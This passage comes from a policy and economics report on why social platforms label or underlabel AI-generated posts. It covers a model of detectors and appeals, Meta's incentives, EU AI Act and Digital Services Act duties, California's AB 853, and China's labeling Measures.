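If f instead runs only from 0.85 to 1, the average loss is 7.5%. At v = 0.8, every creator then uses AI, however good the detector is, because saving half the production cost is worth more than the lost likes. A better detector therefore only puts labels on more posts. Raising its accuracy from 60% to 90% cuts profit from 0.229 to 0.224, so better detection now costs the platform money even when AI posts are poor. The loss is only about 2%, and it would be smaller in practice because the model counts every skipped post as lost revenue, while most viewers who skip a labeled post watch something else on the same platform.

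So the measured discount weakens both the platform's reason to label and its reason not to. Small effects that the model leaves out could determine whether labeling pays.

### Appeals that fail

Wu and colleagues assume that when the detector flags a handmade post, the creator appeals at no cost and always wins, so no handmade post stays mislabeled in their model. This is a large omission, because a detector that is right 60% of the time flags 40% of handmade posts. Real appeals take time and sometimes fail. One illustrator won an appeal on Pinterest, but the platform labeled their next drawing too.

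It's easy to put failed appeals back in. Suppose that some share of the wrong labels stays on, and that such a label reduces a handmade post's revenue by the same factor f as a correct label does for an AI post. At v = 0.8, without a declaration rule, the results are:

| Wrong labels that stay on | Creators working by hand, detector 60% / 90% accurate | Platform profit, detector 60% / 90% accurate |
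|---|---|---|
| None | 67% / 78% | 0.273 / 0.282 |
| A quarter | 59% / 77% | 0.250 / 0.277 |
| All | 0% / 75% | 0.168 / 0.264 |

With the weaker detector and no successful appeals, nobody works by hand, because handmade posts get labeled so often that doing so is no longer worth the extra money. A better detector is also worth more to the platform when some wrong labels stay on. Raising accuracy from 60% to 90% adds 0.027 to profit if a quarter of wrong labels remain, compared with 0.009 if appeals always work.

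If the platform showed no labels, every creator would use AI and profit would be 0.24. With the 60% detector, that is more than the platform would earn by labeling if more than about 35% of the wrong labels went uncorrected. In this version of the model, a platform with a poor detector and a poor appeals process would earn more by not labeling, even though labeling would be more profitable if it could correct its mistakes.

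These losses are large because the label halves revenue on average. With the 7.5% discount, wrongly labeling a tenth of handmade posts would cost under 1% of the revenue from handmade posts. In the model, the creators who keep working by hand are also those with the lowest f, whose audiences care most about authenticity, so they lose the most from a wrong label. This fits the complaints from photographers and illustrators.

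Another weakness is that the model uses a single accuracy figure, b, so its detector is as likely to flag a handmade post as to miss an AI one. Real platforms can raise their threshold to flag few handmade posts, even though they then miss more AI ones, and most probably do, but the model can't represent that choice.

Wu and colleagues also predict that platforms should relax enforcement as AI improves. In their model, a platform first sets fines high enough to deter all hiding, then lowers them, and finally drops them. But in 2026 platforms tightened enforcement while generators kept improving. YouTube began labeling undeclared videos in May, and Meta began limiting the reach of undeclared realistic posts in December. Perhaps AI posts are still worth less than the model's upper limit. It's at least as likely that law and public anger, which the model leaves out, pushed platforms to tighten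 enforcement.

### Platforms that make their own AI content

The creators in the model are all independent of the platform. In reality, several platforms also own image and video generators, which gives them a stake in how people receive AI content.

Meta has been the most open about its plans. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Mark Zuckerberg described two eras of social media, the first of posts from friends and the second of posts from creators, and said Meta would use AI to add "yet another huge corpus of content on top of those". The company had just launched Vibes, a feed of AI-made videos in its Meta AI app. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said that people had made over 20 billion images with Meta's products, and that they were generating more than ten times as much media in the app as before Vibes launched.

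In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg promised "a whole new and nearly infinite universe of personalized content" from Meta's new image and video models. More than 9 million small businesses were then using at least one of the company's AI tools for making ads.

None of these figures shows what AI content earns. Meta didn't give the starting number for the tenfold growth, and it reported no revenue for Vibes. Its automated ad tools reached a rate of over $75 billion a year, but they also choose audiences, placements and budgets, so most of that money may have little to do with AI pictures.

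Meta needs its AI spending to pay off. Meta (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion, up 26% from a year earlier, but costs rose 68% and the operating margin fell from 40% to 20%. This gives Meta a reason to promote AI content, but a weaker reason to hide that the content is AI. Vibes is openly a feed of AI videos, and Zuckerberg said in its first weeks that retention was "looking good".

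A platform that expects to profit from its own AI videos can afford to label them, because it doesn't have to share their revenue with creators. Zou and Xu (2026) note in *After One-Click Video* that YouTube pays creators 55% of the net ad revenue on long videos, so it keeps 45 cents of each dollar. If YouTube generated the video itself, it would keep the whole dollar, less the cost of computing. Even if a label reduced that video's revenue by 7%, YouTube would keep 93 cents before computing costs. The difference is smaller on Instagram, where most posts earn their creators no ad money.

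The best test of motive available to outsiders has been how platforms treat the output of their own tools, since no detection is necessary. In 2025, Indicator found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label such content, which looked bad. In the September 2026 upload experiment, every platform labeled all of its own company's files and did worse on files from elsewhere. A company trying to disguise its own AI content would do the reverse. The 2026 test used only a handful of files, but it makes the earlier failures look more like poor connections between departments than a policy.

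### The money at stake

Suppose 10% of the posts that people see on Meta's apps are AI-made, all of them carry labels that people notice, and each label cuts the viewing time a post brings the platform by 1%. The 1% comes from the earlier example of viewers who skip a labeled video but mostly watch another. Total viewing time then falls by 0.1%. By this rough calculation, Meta might lose about $59 million a quarter, or 0.1% of its $59.4 billion in ad revenue for the second quarter of 2026.

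This is small for Meta, but not for the teams that run the feed. On the July 2026 call, Li highlighted the largest improvement Meta had ever made to Reels ranking in one release, which raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%. Sessions and viewing time are different measures, but a label that reduced viewing time by 0.1% could cancel much of the gain from a year's best engineering work. A product manager with session targets would have reason to delay a labeling project without wanting to deceive anyone.

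The loss grows with the share of AI posts. *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a test by Kapwing, a video-editing software company, in which 59% of the videos recommended to a new TikTok account were slop, meaning low-quality, mass-produced AI content. That was about three times the rate on YouTube. A new account has no viewing history, so regular users may see less. At 59%, the same calculation gives a loss of about 0.6%, and the actual loss is probably larger because viewers who dislike AI would have fewer other videos to turn to.

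Labels on ads could matter more to platforms than labels on posts. Meta would lose at most about $2 billion a quarter if a prominent label cut clicks by a third, as the advertising trade body IAB found, and a tenth of Meta's ad revenue came from ads with such labels. The actual loss would be far smaller, because Meta would show other ads in place of those that people stopped clicking. But the labels would affect advertisers who pay Meta, many of whom made their images with its own tools.

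### What labels could bring in

Platforms have cited trust as a reason to label. When Meta promised labels in February 2024, Nick Clegg said users "have told us they appreciate transparency around this new technology". In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, about three quarters of people wanted AI labels on social media. But people can want labels without using a platform more because of them, and neither source shows that labels increase use.

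Wu and colleagues' model leaves out the most plausible way missing labels could hurt a platform. Its viewers lose trust only in creators the platform has caught, never in the feed as a whole. Suppose that each ten percentage points of unlabeled AI in the feed makes people engage less with everything. With the original discount and v = 2, better detection would benefit the platform only if that loss were above 3.4% for each ten points. With the smaller discount of 7.5%, a loss of 0.8% would be enough. So if the discount is really as small as the TikTok data suggest, even a mild loss of trust in the feed would justify labeling. Nobody seems to have measured that loss, and a platform would find it hard to detect in its own short tests, because suspicion probably builds over months.

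Too much AI content could also hurt the platform by making its feed less varied. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, models a platform that earns most when the mix of posts matches the mix of viewers' tastes. AI tools produce some kinds of post more readily than others, so creators who rely on them make too many of those and too few of the rest. If viewers divide evenly between two genres but 90% of posts are in the first, the platform earns about 11% less than it would with an even split, in the version of the model that gives viewers and posts equal weight. This is a strong reason to limit AI content but not a reason to label it, because Chaimanowong's remedy is to pay creators more for posts that the feed lacks, which requires no detector.

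Zou and Xu worry that platforms will find it harder to pick out good videos as uploads grow. A platform tests a new upload on perhaps a hundred viewers, and shows it to five hundred and then more if they like it. Viewers have limited time for these tests. In September 2026 people began asking a language model to write programs that draw explainer videos, and Zou, whose team used to need five days for one animated science video, can now make three to five a day. In their toy simulation, good videos start at 5% of uploads, and nearly everything that reaches the largest audience is good until uploads triple. If uploads grow tenfold and the number of good ones stays the same, only about 12% of what gets through is good. The numbers are illustrative, but halving or doubling any one of them didn't change the direction of the result.

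A platform could ease this problem by testing AI uploads on fewer viewers. Zou and Xu would rather sort videos by whether people watch them to meet a need or to enjoy the work itself. Platforms that train generators on users' posts also have to tell human from AI content, since training on AI output can degrade a model. People who want less AI in their feeds can get it only if the platform knows which posts are AI-made. On the July 2026 call, Meta described an Instagram page where users write what they want to see in their own words. Over 80% of the people who used a similar tool on Facebook kept using it.

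These are all reasons to detect AI content, and the platform can act on them without telling viewers. It can filter out AI videos or show them to fewer test viewers. Of the benefits a platform might hope for, only viewers' trust clearly depends on a visible label. Andy Parsons of Adobe noted that platforms sometimes use C2PA data only internally, and this may be why.

Advertisers give platforms reasons both for and against labeling. Zou and Xu list satisfying them among a platform's basic needs, and a brand may dislike appearing beside slop. Here too, the platform can keep ads away from such posts without showing a label. There seems to be no published figure showing that advertisers pay more to appear next to labeled posts, and the study of Meta ads that Rijo reported suggests that advertisers almost never disclose AI in their own ads.

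Even so, platforms have recently made labels easier to see. *AI Labels Everywhere* (Satish M, 2026) lists YouTube's more prominent labels, an updated "AI info" label on Meta's ads, and a panel called "How this ad was made" that Google added to ads on Search, YouTube and Discover. Satish M advises marketers to design their ads as if people will see the label. Given the timing, these changes are only weak evidence of goodwill. *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026) names the EU, India, China and New York as places where the law now requires AI labels on some ads. Bad publicity may also have played a part. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) describes a week in which companies withdrew AI features within days of launching them and platforms turned against slop that their own tools had helped to create.

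### Cost, priority and coordination

Platforms could underlabel AI content even if they don't want to hide it. They might find labeling too expensive, have higher priorities, or depend on companies that don't cooperate.

Cost is the weakest of these explanations for a company of Meta's size. Li said on the July 2026 call that a large language model already processes every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram for things such as topic and tone, and that the results feed Meta's ranking, recommendation and policy enforcement systems. Judging whether a picture is real is harder than judging its topic, and a language model may do it badly. But Meta already pays to examine every post, and reading a metadata field costs far less than that. Human review of appeals costs more, but the earlier example of $230 million a year would still be only about 0.14% of the $165 billion to $169 billion that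 Meta expects to spend in 2026. Cost is a more believable obstacle for a smaller platform such as Pinterest.

Low priority explains more of the underlabeling, and both Hany Farid and Brendan Quinn offered that explanation to Indicator. It fits failures that vary with the upload device or the version of a file format, which nobody would plan. It also fits the improvement after outsiders published audits. In his opening remarks on both earnings calls, Zuckerberg talked about AI content at length and did not mention AI labels. Earnings calls rarely deal with moderation, so this is weak evidence, but it shows which part of the AI business the company wanted investors to hear about.

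Neglect and incentives are hard to separate. Companies give priority to work that earns money or avoids trouble, and labeling did little of either until regulators and journalists took an interest. Claire Wardle, who studies communication at Cornell University, told Indicator that researchers and regulators need regular audits and can't assume that a system works because a company has launched it. If neglect is the main cause of underlabeling, audits should work well, because they embarrass companies that ignore the problem.

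Lack of coordination explains failures on files that come from other companies. David Evan Harris told Indicator that consistent labeling requires coordination that platforms "seem either unwilling or unable to undertake". Henry Ajder, who advises companies and governments on deepfakes, said that platforms "may be making the right kinds of noises" but lack a united front. Poor coordination would produce the September 2026 results, in which platforms labeled all of their own files but were inconsistent with files from other companies. It can't explain why Google and Meta failed in 2025 to label content made with their own tools, and it doesn't easily explain why TikTok, X and YouTube missed files with valid Content Credentials that Instagram labeled.

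Competition may make a platform hesitate to label first, even if it would accept labels when its rivals did the same. If only one video platform puts prominent labels on AI posts, creators who depend on AI have a reason to post their best work elsewhere. Wu and colleagues' model has a single platform that creators can't leave, so it doesn't capture this effect.

### Evidence of intent

A company deliberately underlabels if it knows, or could easily know, that certain posts are AI-made and withholds labels to protect engagement or revenue. The most direct proof would be an internal test showing that labels reduced viewing, followed by a decision to show fewer labels for that reason. A document explaining why a team chose its detection threshold would also help, especially if it listed lost revenue among the reasons.

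No such document seems to have become public. Parsons's remark about data that platforms read but don't display comes closest, but he named no platform and gave no motive. Some evidence points the other way. The hidden markers that AI Forensics found on some TikTok videos suggest that TikTok's system checked those videos and wrongly cleared them. Some platforms told the Partnership on AI that they preferred to label too much during the 2024 elections. Meta hid the label on edited pictures that year, but it did so openly, after photographers complained.

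Outsiders could look for evidence of intent without internal documents by uploading the same AI videos from popular accounts that earn ad money and from new accounts that don't. If the platform cares only about accuracy, it should label both groups equally often. About 100 files in each group would be enough to detect a difference between labeling rates of 60% and 40%. A gap wouldn't prove intent, because a platform may reasonably trust established accounts more, but a gap on files with valid Content Credentials would be very hard to explain innocently.

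A regulator with access to a company's records could do better by comparing how many posts the company's systems identified as AI-made with how many got a visible label. Meta already runs much of what this count would require, since its systems attach signals to every public Instagram post and pass them to policy enforcement.

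## What EU law requires

The EU's most specific labeling duties come from the AI Act and fall on the companies that make AI tools and some of the people who use them, not on the platforms that show the results. Platforms come under an older law, the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest of them to reduce the risks their services create and lists labels as one way to do so.

### Who owes what

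Two duties in Article 50 of the AI Act matter for social media. Article 50(2) applies to providers, the companies that offer an AI system under their own name. They must mark the images, video, sound and text that the system produces so that software can recognize them as AI-made. Article 50(4) applies to deployers, the people or organizations that use such a system under their own authority. If they make a deepfake, they must tell viewers that AI generated or altered it.

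A provider's mark can be invisible, but people must be able to see or hear a deployer's disclosure without special tools. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, adopted on 20 July 2026, a notice "hidden under layers of menu options" is not clear enough. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

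The Act exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, which the Commission says can include making deepfakes and sharing them on social media. An earlier draft seems to have been stricter about at least some deepfakes posted publicly. Under the final version, the Act does not require someone who posts the invented flood for fun to disclose to viewers that it is AI-generated, however many people see it. Anyone who regularly earns money from the activity counts as a professional, including paid influencers and probably many creators who receive a share of a platform's ad revenue.

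The duty also depends on who used the AI tool. If the page that posted the fake Haifa strike video posted a similar one today, its owner might well count as a professional, because the page was eligible to earn money from Facebook. Living in the Philippines would not necessarily exempt the owner, because posting a deepfake on the open internet can bring a foreign deployer under the Act. But if the owner had only copied the nearly identical TikTok video, they would not be a deployer, because they would not have used the AI tool.

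| Who | Duty under EU law |
|---|---|
| Company that offers an image or video generator | Mark the output and make a way of detecting the mark available |
| Business or paid creator who makes a deepfake | Tell viewers that it is AI-made or altered |
| Private person who makes and posts a deepfake | None under the AI Act |
| Person who reposts someone else's deepfake | None under the AI Act |
| Very large platform that shows users' posts | Reduce systemic risks under the Digital Services Act |

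One company can have several of these roles. Meta is a provider when it offers its image generator, and it would be a deployer if it used AI to make a deepfake for its own advertising. It is neither a provider nor a deployer when it only shows what users post.

### When a picture counts as a deepfake

The Commission divides the AI Act's definition of a deepfake into four conditions, and a picture must meet all of them:

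- **Resemblance.** The picture must be highly similar to its subject, though not identical.
- **Existing.** The subject must exist, or be something that could plausibly exist or have existed. A realistic portrait of an invented person therefore qualifies, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not.
- **Persons, objects, places, entities or events.** This covers almost anything a camera could record, including animals.
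- **False appearance.** The picture must wrongly seem authentic or truthful to someone in its likely audience.

The last condition requires the most judgment. The maker need not intend to deceive anyone. If children or older people are likely to see the picture, it can be enough that it would fool them. A photorealistic picture is more likely to be a deepfake, but it isn't always one, because film viewers, for example, expect artificial backgrounds.

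Some AI edits are too minor to trigger either duty. Providers do not have to mark the result if their tool only helps with standard editing or does not substantially change the picture or its meaning. The Commission's examples are minor cropping, leveling a horizon, removing noise or dust spots, and filling in pixels to fit a different aspect ratio.

A cropped photograph therefore normally needs no mark and no disclosure, even if AI fills the empty corners after someone straightens it. The same would be true of the Coney Island portrait, if the theory about it is right, and of the backgrounds that one Adobe user widened to fit Instagram's format. Instagram labeled both in 2024. A crop can still mislead, for example by cutting an armed man out of a confrontation, but the AI Act does not apply if nobody used AI.

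What EU law requires when someone removes an object with AI depends on the object. The Commission cites removing a passerby from the background as an edit that may be too minor to create a deepfake. Peter Yan's removal of a trash bin from a photo of Mount Fuji would probably fall into the same category. Removing a weapon from a photo of a protest changes what the picture shows, so the tool must mark it, and the result is almost certainly a deepfake. The Commission is also stricter about journalistic images, where substantial AI editing of the background can affect whether people should trust the picture.

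A fully generated street scene, such as the photorealistic picture of a flooded high street, meets all four conditions. The street does not have to be real, as long as such a street could exist and flood.

| Picture | Must the AI tool mark it? | Is it a deepfake? |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph cropped or straightened | No | No |
| Photograph with dust removed | No | No |
| Travel photograph with a passerby removed | Probably not | Probably not |
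| Protest photograph with a weapon removed | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Photorealistic generated flood | Yes | Yes |
| Generated sphinx over the Eiffel Tower | Yes | No |

The rule is sensible but hard for software to apply. An editing program removes a trash bin and a weapon in the same way and cannot reliably detect which removal changes the picture's meaning. A company that wants to avoid a fine will probably mark both edits. A platform that reads the mark then has the same problem Instagram had in 2024, because the file shows that AI edited the picture but not whether the edit mattered.

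### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes how companies can meet these duties. Independent experts wrote the Code, which the Commission published on 10 June, and signing it is voluntary. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate on 8 and 9 July. Authorities will therefore mainly check whether signatories follow the Code, though following it does not prove that they comply with the law.

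Providers who sign commit to marking their output, offering a free way to detect the marks, making both work reliably, and testing and documenting the results. Most of their images, audio and video must carry both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because the experts concluded that neither is enough alone. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signal in the file that shows which detector to use. That would remove one of the obstacles in the September 2026 upload experiment, where TikTok missed two images that contained Google's SynthID watermark.

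Public checks could not read a watermark in most of the 17 files in that experiment, though some may have had one that only its maker could detect. Systems already on the market still had until December to comply.

The experts left classifiers optional because they concluded that software for detecting unmarked AI content was not yet mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. This conclusion is consistent with detectors' poor results on new generators and compressed files, but it leaves platforms without an approved method for files that have lost their marks.

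Deployers who sign also commit to disclose deepfakes with a suitable icon or label, set up internal checks, adapt the disclosure for art and satire so that it does not spoil the work, and have people review any AI-written text on public matters that they publish without a label. Viewers must be able to notice the label without doing anything. In a video, it should appear at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals.

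The Commission offers deployers three free icons, labeled "AI generated", "AI modified" and just "AI". In user tests in several member states, people found the icons with an explanatory word clearer and easier to notice. The wording Meta chose in 2024, "AI info", has no such word, so the tests are evidence against it.

The European Commission listed 266 signatories on 18 November 2026, 103 as providers and 219 as deployers. Meta, Google and LinkedIn's owner Microsoft signed only the providers' part. TikTok, X and Pinterest were not on the list. Of the ten tools in the September experiment, only those of Meta, Google and OpenAI came from signatories.

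It is reasonable for platform owners to sign as providers, since that is their main role under the AI Act, but the result is odd for Meta. The Code commits Meta to make its best efforts to keep the metadata when someone feeds a marked picture into its image generator, but only "encourages" Meta to keep it when someone uploads the same picture to Instagram. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, linked the signature to Meta's work on labels since February 2024, but the signature does not commit Meta to label users' posts.

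Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, pointed to the C2PA standard and Google's work with other companies on SynthID. Those tools help platforms recognize AI content, but they do not oblige YouTube to label it. The law firm Slaughter and May has criticized the Code for leaving open key questions about AI content on social media.

Companies can legally decline to sign the Code, but they then have to show in some other way that they comply with the law. The Commission expects them to compare their own measures with those in the Code, and they may also get more requests for information.

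### Dates, fines and enforcers

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment, which the law firm Cooley reports took effect on 27 July, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. That deadline has passed. Deployers got no extension and have had to disclose new deepfakes since August.

Deepfakes made before 2 August need no label, even if someone posts them later. This spares companies from searching old archives, but it makes the rule harder to enforce on social media. A creator can claim that a video dates from July, and a platform's processing of the upload often removes the signed time record that could disprove it.

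A provider or deployer that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether it was deliberate, so a single forgotten label is unlikely to bring a fine near the maximum.

Who enforces the rule depends on the system. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office, part of the Commission, now exclusively supervises AI systems built into very large platforms. It also supervises systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company. National authorities handle most other cases, including those of most businesses and influencers who make deepfakes with someone else's tool.

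Many countries were slow to prepare for enforcement. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reported in August that only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission by March who their contact point for enforcement was, though the deadline had been August 2025. Some have probably caught up since, but enforcing the duty that affects feeds most directly, disclosing deepfakes, largely depends on the authorities that were least ready. The AI Office has opened a public complaint tool, but it covers only cases the Office itself supervises.

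### What the Digital Services Act asks of platforms

Under the AI Act, a platform does not become a deployer by showing or labeling a user's deepfake. The Commission "strongly encouraged" platforms to preserve providers' marks and help people recognize AI content, but the Act does not require either. A platform can therefore strip the provenance data from every upload without breaking the Act.

The Digital Services Act goes further for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, they must identify, assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to elections, public debate, public security and fundamental rights. One possible measure, listed in Article 35(1)(k), is to mark realistic generated or manipulated content prominently and give users an easy way to declare it.

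Under this rule, a platform can choose measures other than labeling every deepfake if they are reasonable, proportionate and effective, so it could argue that fact-checking or removing dangerous fakes reduces the risk enough. The Commission would have to show that the platform's measures fall short as a whole. The finding that only a third of deepfakes on risky subjects had a label would help the Commission's case but would not prove it.

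Other documents make it harder for platforms to justify leaving synthetic content unlabeled. The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend that platforms label deepfakes clearly and keep the labels when users reshare the content. Under the 2025 Code of Conduct on Disinformation, companies including the owners of Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have committed to policies against manipulative uses of generative AI.

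Article 35(1)(k) also applies to deceptive media made without AI, so it would include the edited Biden clip, which Meta's "AI info" label does not cover. A company that built its labeling system to satisfy this provision would need a label for deceptive editing as well as one for AI.

Platforms must also enforce their own rules, including any that require users to declare AI content, which gives them some reason to keep those rules narrow. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that X has no explicit requirement to declare AI content, so it has less to enforce than YouTube, although it must still reduce systemic risks.

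The possible fines are large enough to affect a platform's decision about labeling. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue, which for Meta would be about $15.5 billion at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The earlier rough estimate was that labels might cost Meta $59 million a quarter in lost viewing time, or about $240 million a year. A 1.5% chance each year of the maximum fine would have about the same expected cost. If the likely fine were a tenth of the maximum, the chance would have to be about 15%, so a company that expects small fines or slow investigations may still find it cheaper to wait.

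### What the public database shows

Platforms must explain many of their moderation decisions to affected users and send the explanations to a public EU database. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) counted about 153 million entries for synthetic media from September 2023 to April 2026.

*When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* found that 98.9% of the database entries it examined recorded limits on visibility, a category that includes removing or demoting a post, and that labels made up a small part. According to the paper, the entries cannot show how common synthetic media is, how often platforms label it outside the database, or whether a platform acted because a post was synthetic.

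Rijsbosch and colleagues looked for figures on the four platforms they audited and found even less. They could not filter the entries for labeling decisions, and only Instagram and X seemed to use the synthetic media tag. They could break down only Instagram's data. In that data, 9.31% of entries concerned synthetic media, and 99.97% of those were removals or demotions.

The database behind those figures evidently misses most of Instagram's AI labels, since the August 2026 sample found plenty there. Instagram may not treat adding a label as a decision it has to report. The public record therefore has almost no information on Instagram's labeling, despite extensive information on the content it hides.

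### California's more direct rule

California's AB 853, signed in October 2025, places duties directly on platforms. It amends the state's AI Transparency Act, which David Evan Harris helped write. As enacted, it requires large online platforms to check content for provenance data in a widely adopted format from 1 January 2027. They must tell users when reliable data shows that AI generated or substantially altered the content, and let them inspect that data. They may not knowingly strip the data if keeping it is technically feasible. In the September upload experiment, ten of the missed labels were on files with valid Content Credentials, and a regulator could challenge those misses under a rule like this without proving a systemic risk. But the rule does little for files uploaded without provenance data, which EU law covers through the general duty to reduce risk.

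### A creator's rights against a wrong label

A creator's rights in the EU depend largely on what the platform does besides adding the label. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or demotes a post, or stops it from earning money, for breaking the law or the platform's rules must tell the creator why, and whether software made the decision. Article 20 gives the creator at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform cannot leave the decision on the complaint to software alone. Article 21 lets the creator take the dispute to a certified independent body, whose decision does not bind the platform.

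Meta's December 2026 rule should fall under these provisions because it limits the reach of realistic posts that creators have not declared. A photographer in the EU whose real picture loses reach should therefore get reasons and a human review.

It is less clear whether the Act applies to a label that leaves a post's reach unchanged. The Act covers restrictions on visibility, and a notice on a picture may not restrict anything. Some platforms report labels to the EU database, which suggests they think a label can count as a restriction. If it doesn't, an illustrator whose drawings get Pinterest's "AI modified" label has no right of appeal under Article 20 and depends on whatever process Pinterest chooses to offer.

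Demotion can also be hard to prove. The Munich-based channel Kurzgesagt discovered YouTube's mistake from its view counts. If YouTube demoted the video for breaking YouTube's rules, it owed the channel an explanation. But YouTube could argue that it owed none because its ranking software had only rated the video's quality, as it does for every upload.

As written, EU law punishes missing labels more than wrong ones. A business that fails to disclose a deepfake risks a fine under Article 50, but one that puts an AI label on a real photograph does not breach that article. Deployers who sign the Code of Practice promise to review reports of incorrect labels but to fix only breaches of Article 50, so an unnecessary label could stay. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that neither the Digital Services Act nor its public guidance explains how platforms should handle the risk of mislabeling. Widespread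 mislabeling could count as a systemic risk, because platforms must consider freedom of expression, but a regulator would have to show large-scale harm.

In its daily decisions, a platform may have more reason to avoid wrong labels than missing ones. No one is fined for a single missing label on a private person's deepfake, and the platform risks a fine only if its measures fail as a whole. But each wrong label that reduces a post's reach can bring a complaint that a person has to review.

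The law leads platforms to label more only if the risk of a fine outweighs the cost of those complaints. In the earlier example, a platform that bore a nineteenth of the harm from missing labels would label only posts that were more than 95% likely to be AI-made. If the prospect of fines raised that share to a third, the threshold would fall to 75%. The platform would then label the 1,000 previously unlabeled posts that had an 80% chance of being AI-made.

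## What Chinese law requires and how platforms have responded

Chinese law specifies how platforms must handle each upload, whereas EU law lets the largest platforms choose their own measures. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and three other agencies issued the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content in March 2025. The Measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, which sets out what labels must look like and how companies must write them into files.

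### Tool makers, app stores and users

The official text, *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025), covers text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes that AI generated or synthesized. It defines explicit labels, which users can plainly see or hear, and implicit labels, which are stored in the file's data, where users don't easily notice them.

The definition doesn't require content to look realistic, so it covers cartoons as well as fake news clips. Unlike EU law, the Measures have no exemption for small edits. If someone uses a generative tool to remove a trash bin from a photograph, it is unclear from the text whether the result is AI content.

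Companies that offer AI tools must add an implicit label to the files those tools generate. If the output could confuse the public, they must also add an explicit label that stays in the file when a user downloads it. A company may provide a copy without the explicit label if the user asks for one, the company's terms make the user responsible for labeling, and the company keeps a record for at least six months. The implicit label remains in that copy.

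The standard, *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (国家标准化管理委员会, 2025), sets specific requirements for explicit labels. Pictures and videos must carry text stating that AI generated or synthesized the content. The text must be at an edge or corner, and its height must be at least 5% of the length of the shortest side, or 54 pixels on a phone video 1,080 pixels wide. A video must show the text at the start for at least two seconds, so trimming the opening may remove the only visible mark. An audio file can carry a spoken notice or a short-long, short-short rhythm (Morse code for "AI"), which few listeners are likely to recognize.

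App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI, and check the labeling documents of those that do. Users must declare AI content when they post it, whether or not they post for money. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, provide tools for doing so, or harm other people's rights through improper labeling.

The implicit label is a metadata field whose name includes "AIGC". It records whether the content is AI-made, which company made it and a content number. This is probably the "AIGC" tag that Rijsbosch and colleagues found in files from Kling and HappyHorse. The standard reserves space for a digital signature but doesn't require one, so anyone can forge the field. Watermarks are also optional. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's network management technology bureau, explains in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s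 AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* that watermarks are sturdier, but many smaller sites lack the technical skill to use them. The Chinese system therefore relies mainly on metadata, which a screenshot removes.

### The platform's procedure

Article 6 of the Measures gives platforms three cases to check in order:

| What the platform finds | What the notice must tell viewers | Value in the file |
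|---|---|---|
| The metadata clearly states that the content is AI-made | The content is AI-generated (属于) | 1 |
| No implicit label, but the uploader declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated (可能) | 2 |
| Neither, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated (疑似) | 3 |

In all three cases, the platform must also write its finding, its own name or code and a content number into the file's metadata.

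Suppose someone makes the picture of the flooded street with a Chinese image generator. If they post the downloaded file, the platform reads the metadata and labels the picture as AI-generated. If they post a screenshot and declare it, the platform labels the picture as possibly AI-generated. If they post the screenshot without declaring it, the platform may still detect the words in the corner and label the picture as suspected AI. If they also crop out the corner, only a classifier or a human reviewer can catch it.

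The middle case applies when the uploader declares that the content is AI-generated. The Chinese verb, 声明, means "declare", and the Measures use it again for what people must do when they post AI content. The translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) uses "assert". Inside Privacy (2025), a law firm's blog, says the case applies when "the user reports the content as AI-generated", which sounds like a viewer flagging a stranger's post. A viewer's complaint could at most prompt the platform to look for traces of AI.

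The three notices depend on the type of evidence, not on how likely the content is to be AI-generated. People who declare AI use are nearly always telling the truth, yet the notice on their content says only that it "may be" AI-generated. A picture with the words "AI-generated" printed on it is labeled only "suspected" if its metadata is gone. The firmest notice is based on a metadata field that is unsigned and that anyone could have typed.

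Sources also disagree about whether platforms must look for AI content that lacks metadata. The Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) states that platforms "must actively detect" it, while Yu writes that detection is not mandatory. The text of the Measures supports Yu, because it requires platforms to check metadata but applies the "suspected" notice only once a platform has detected something. A platform that misses a synthetic video without metadata has therefore not clearly broken the Measures.

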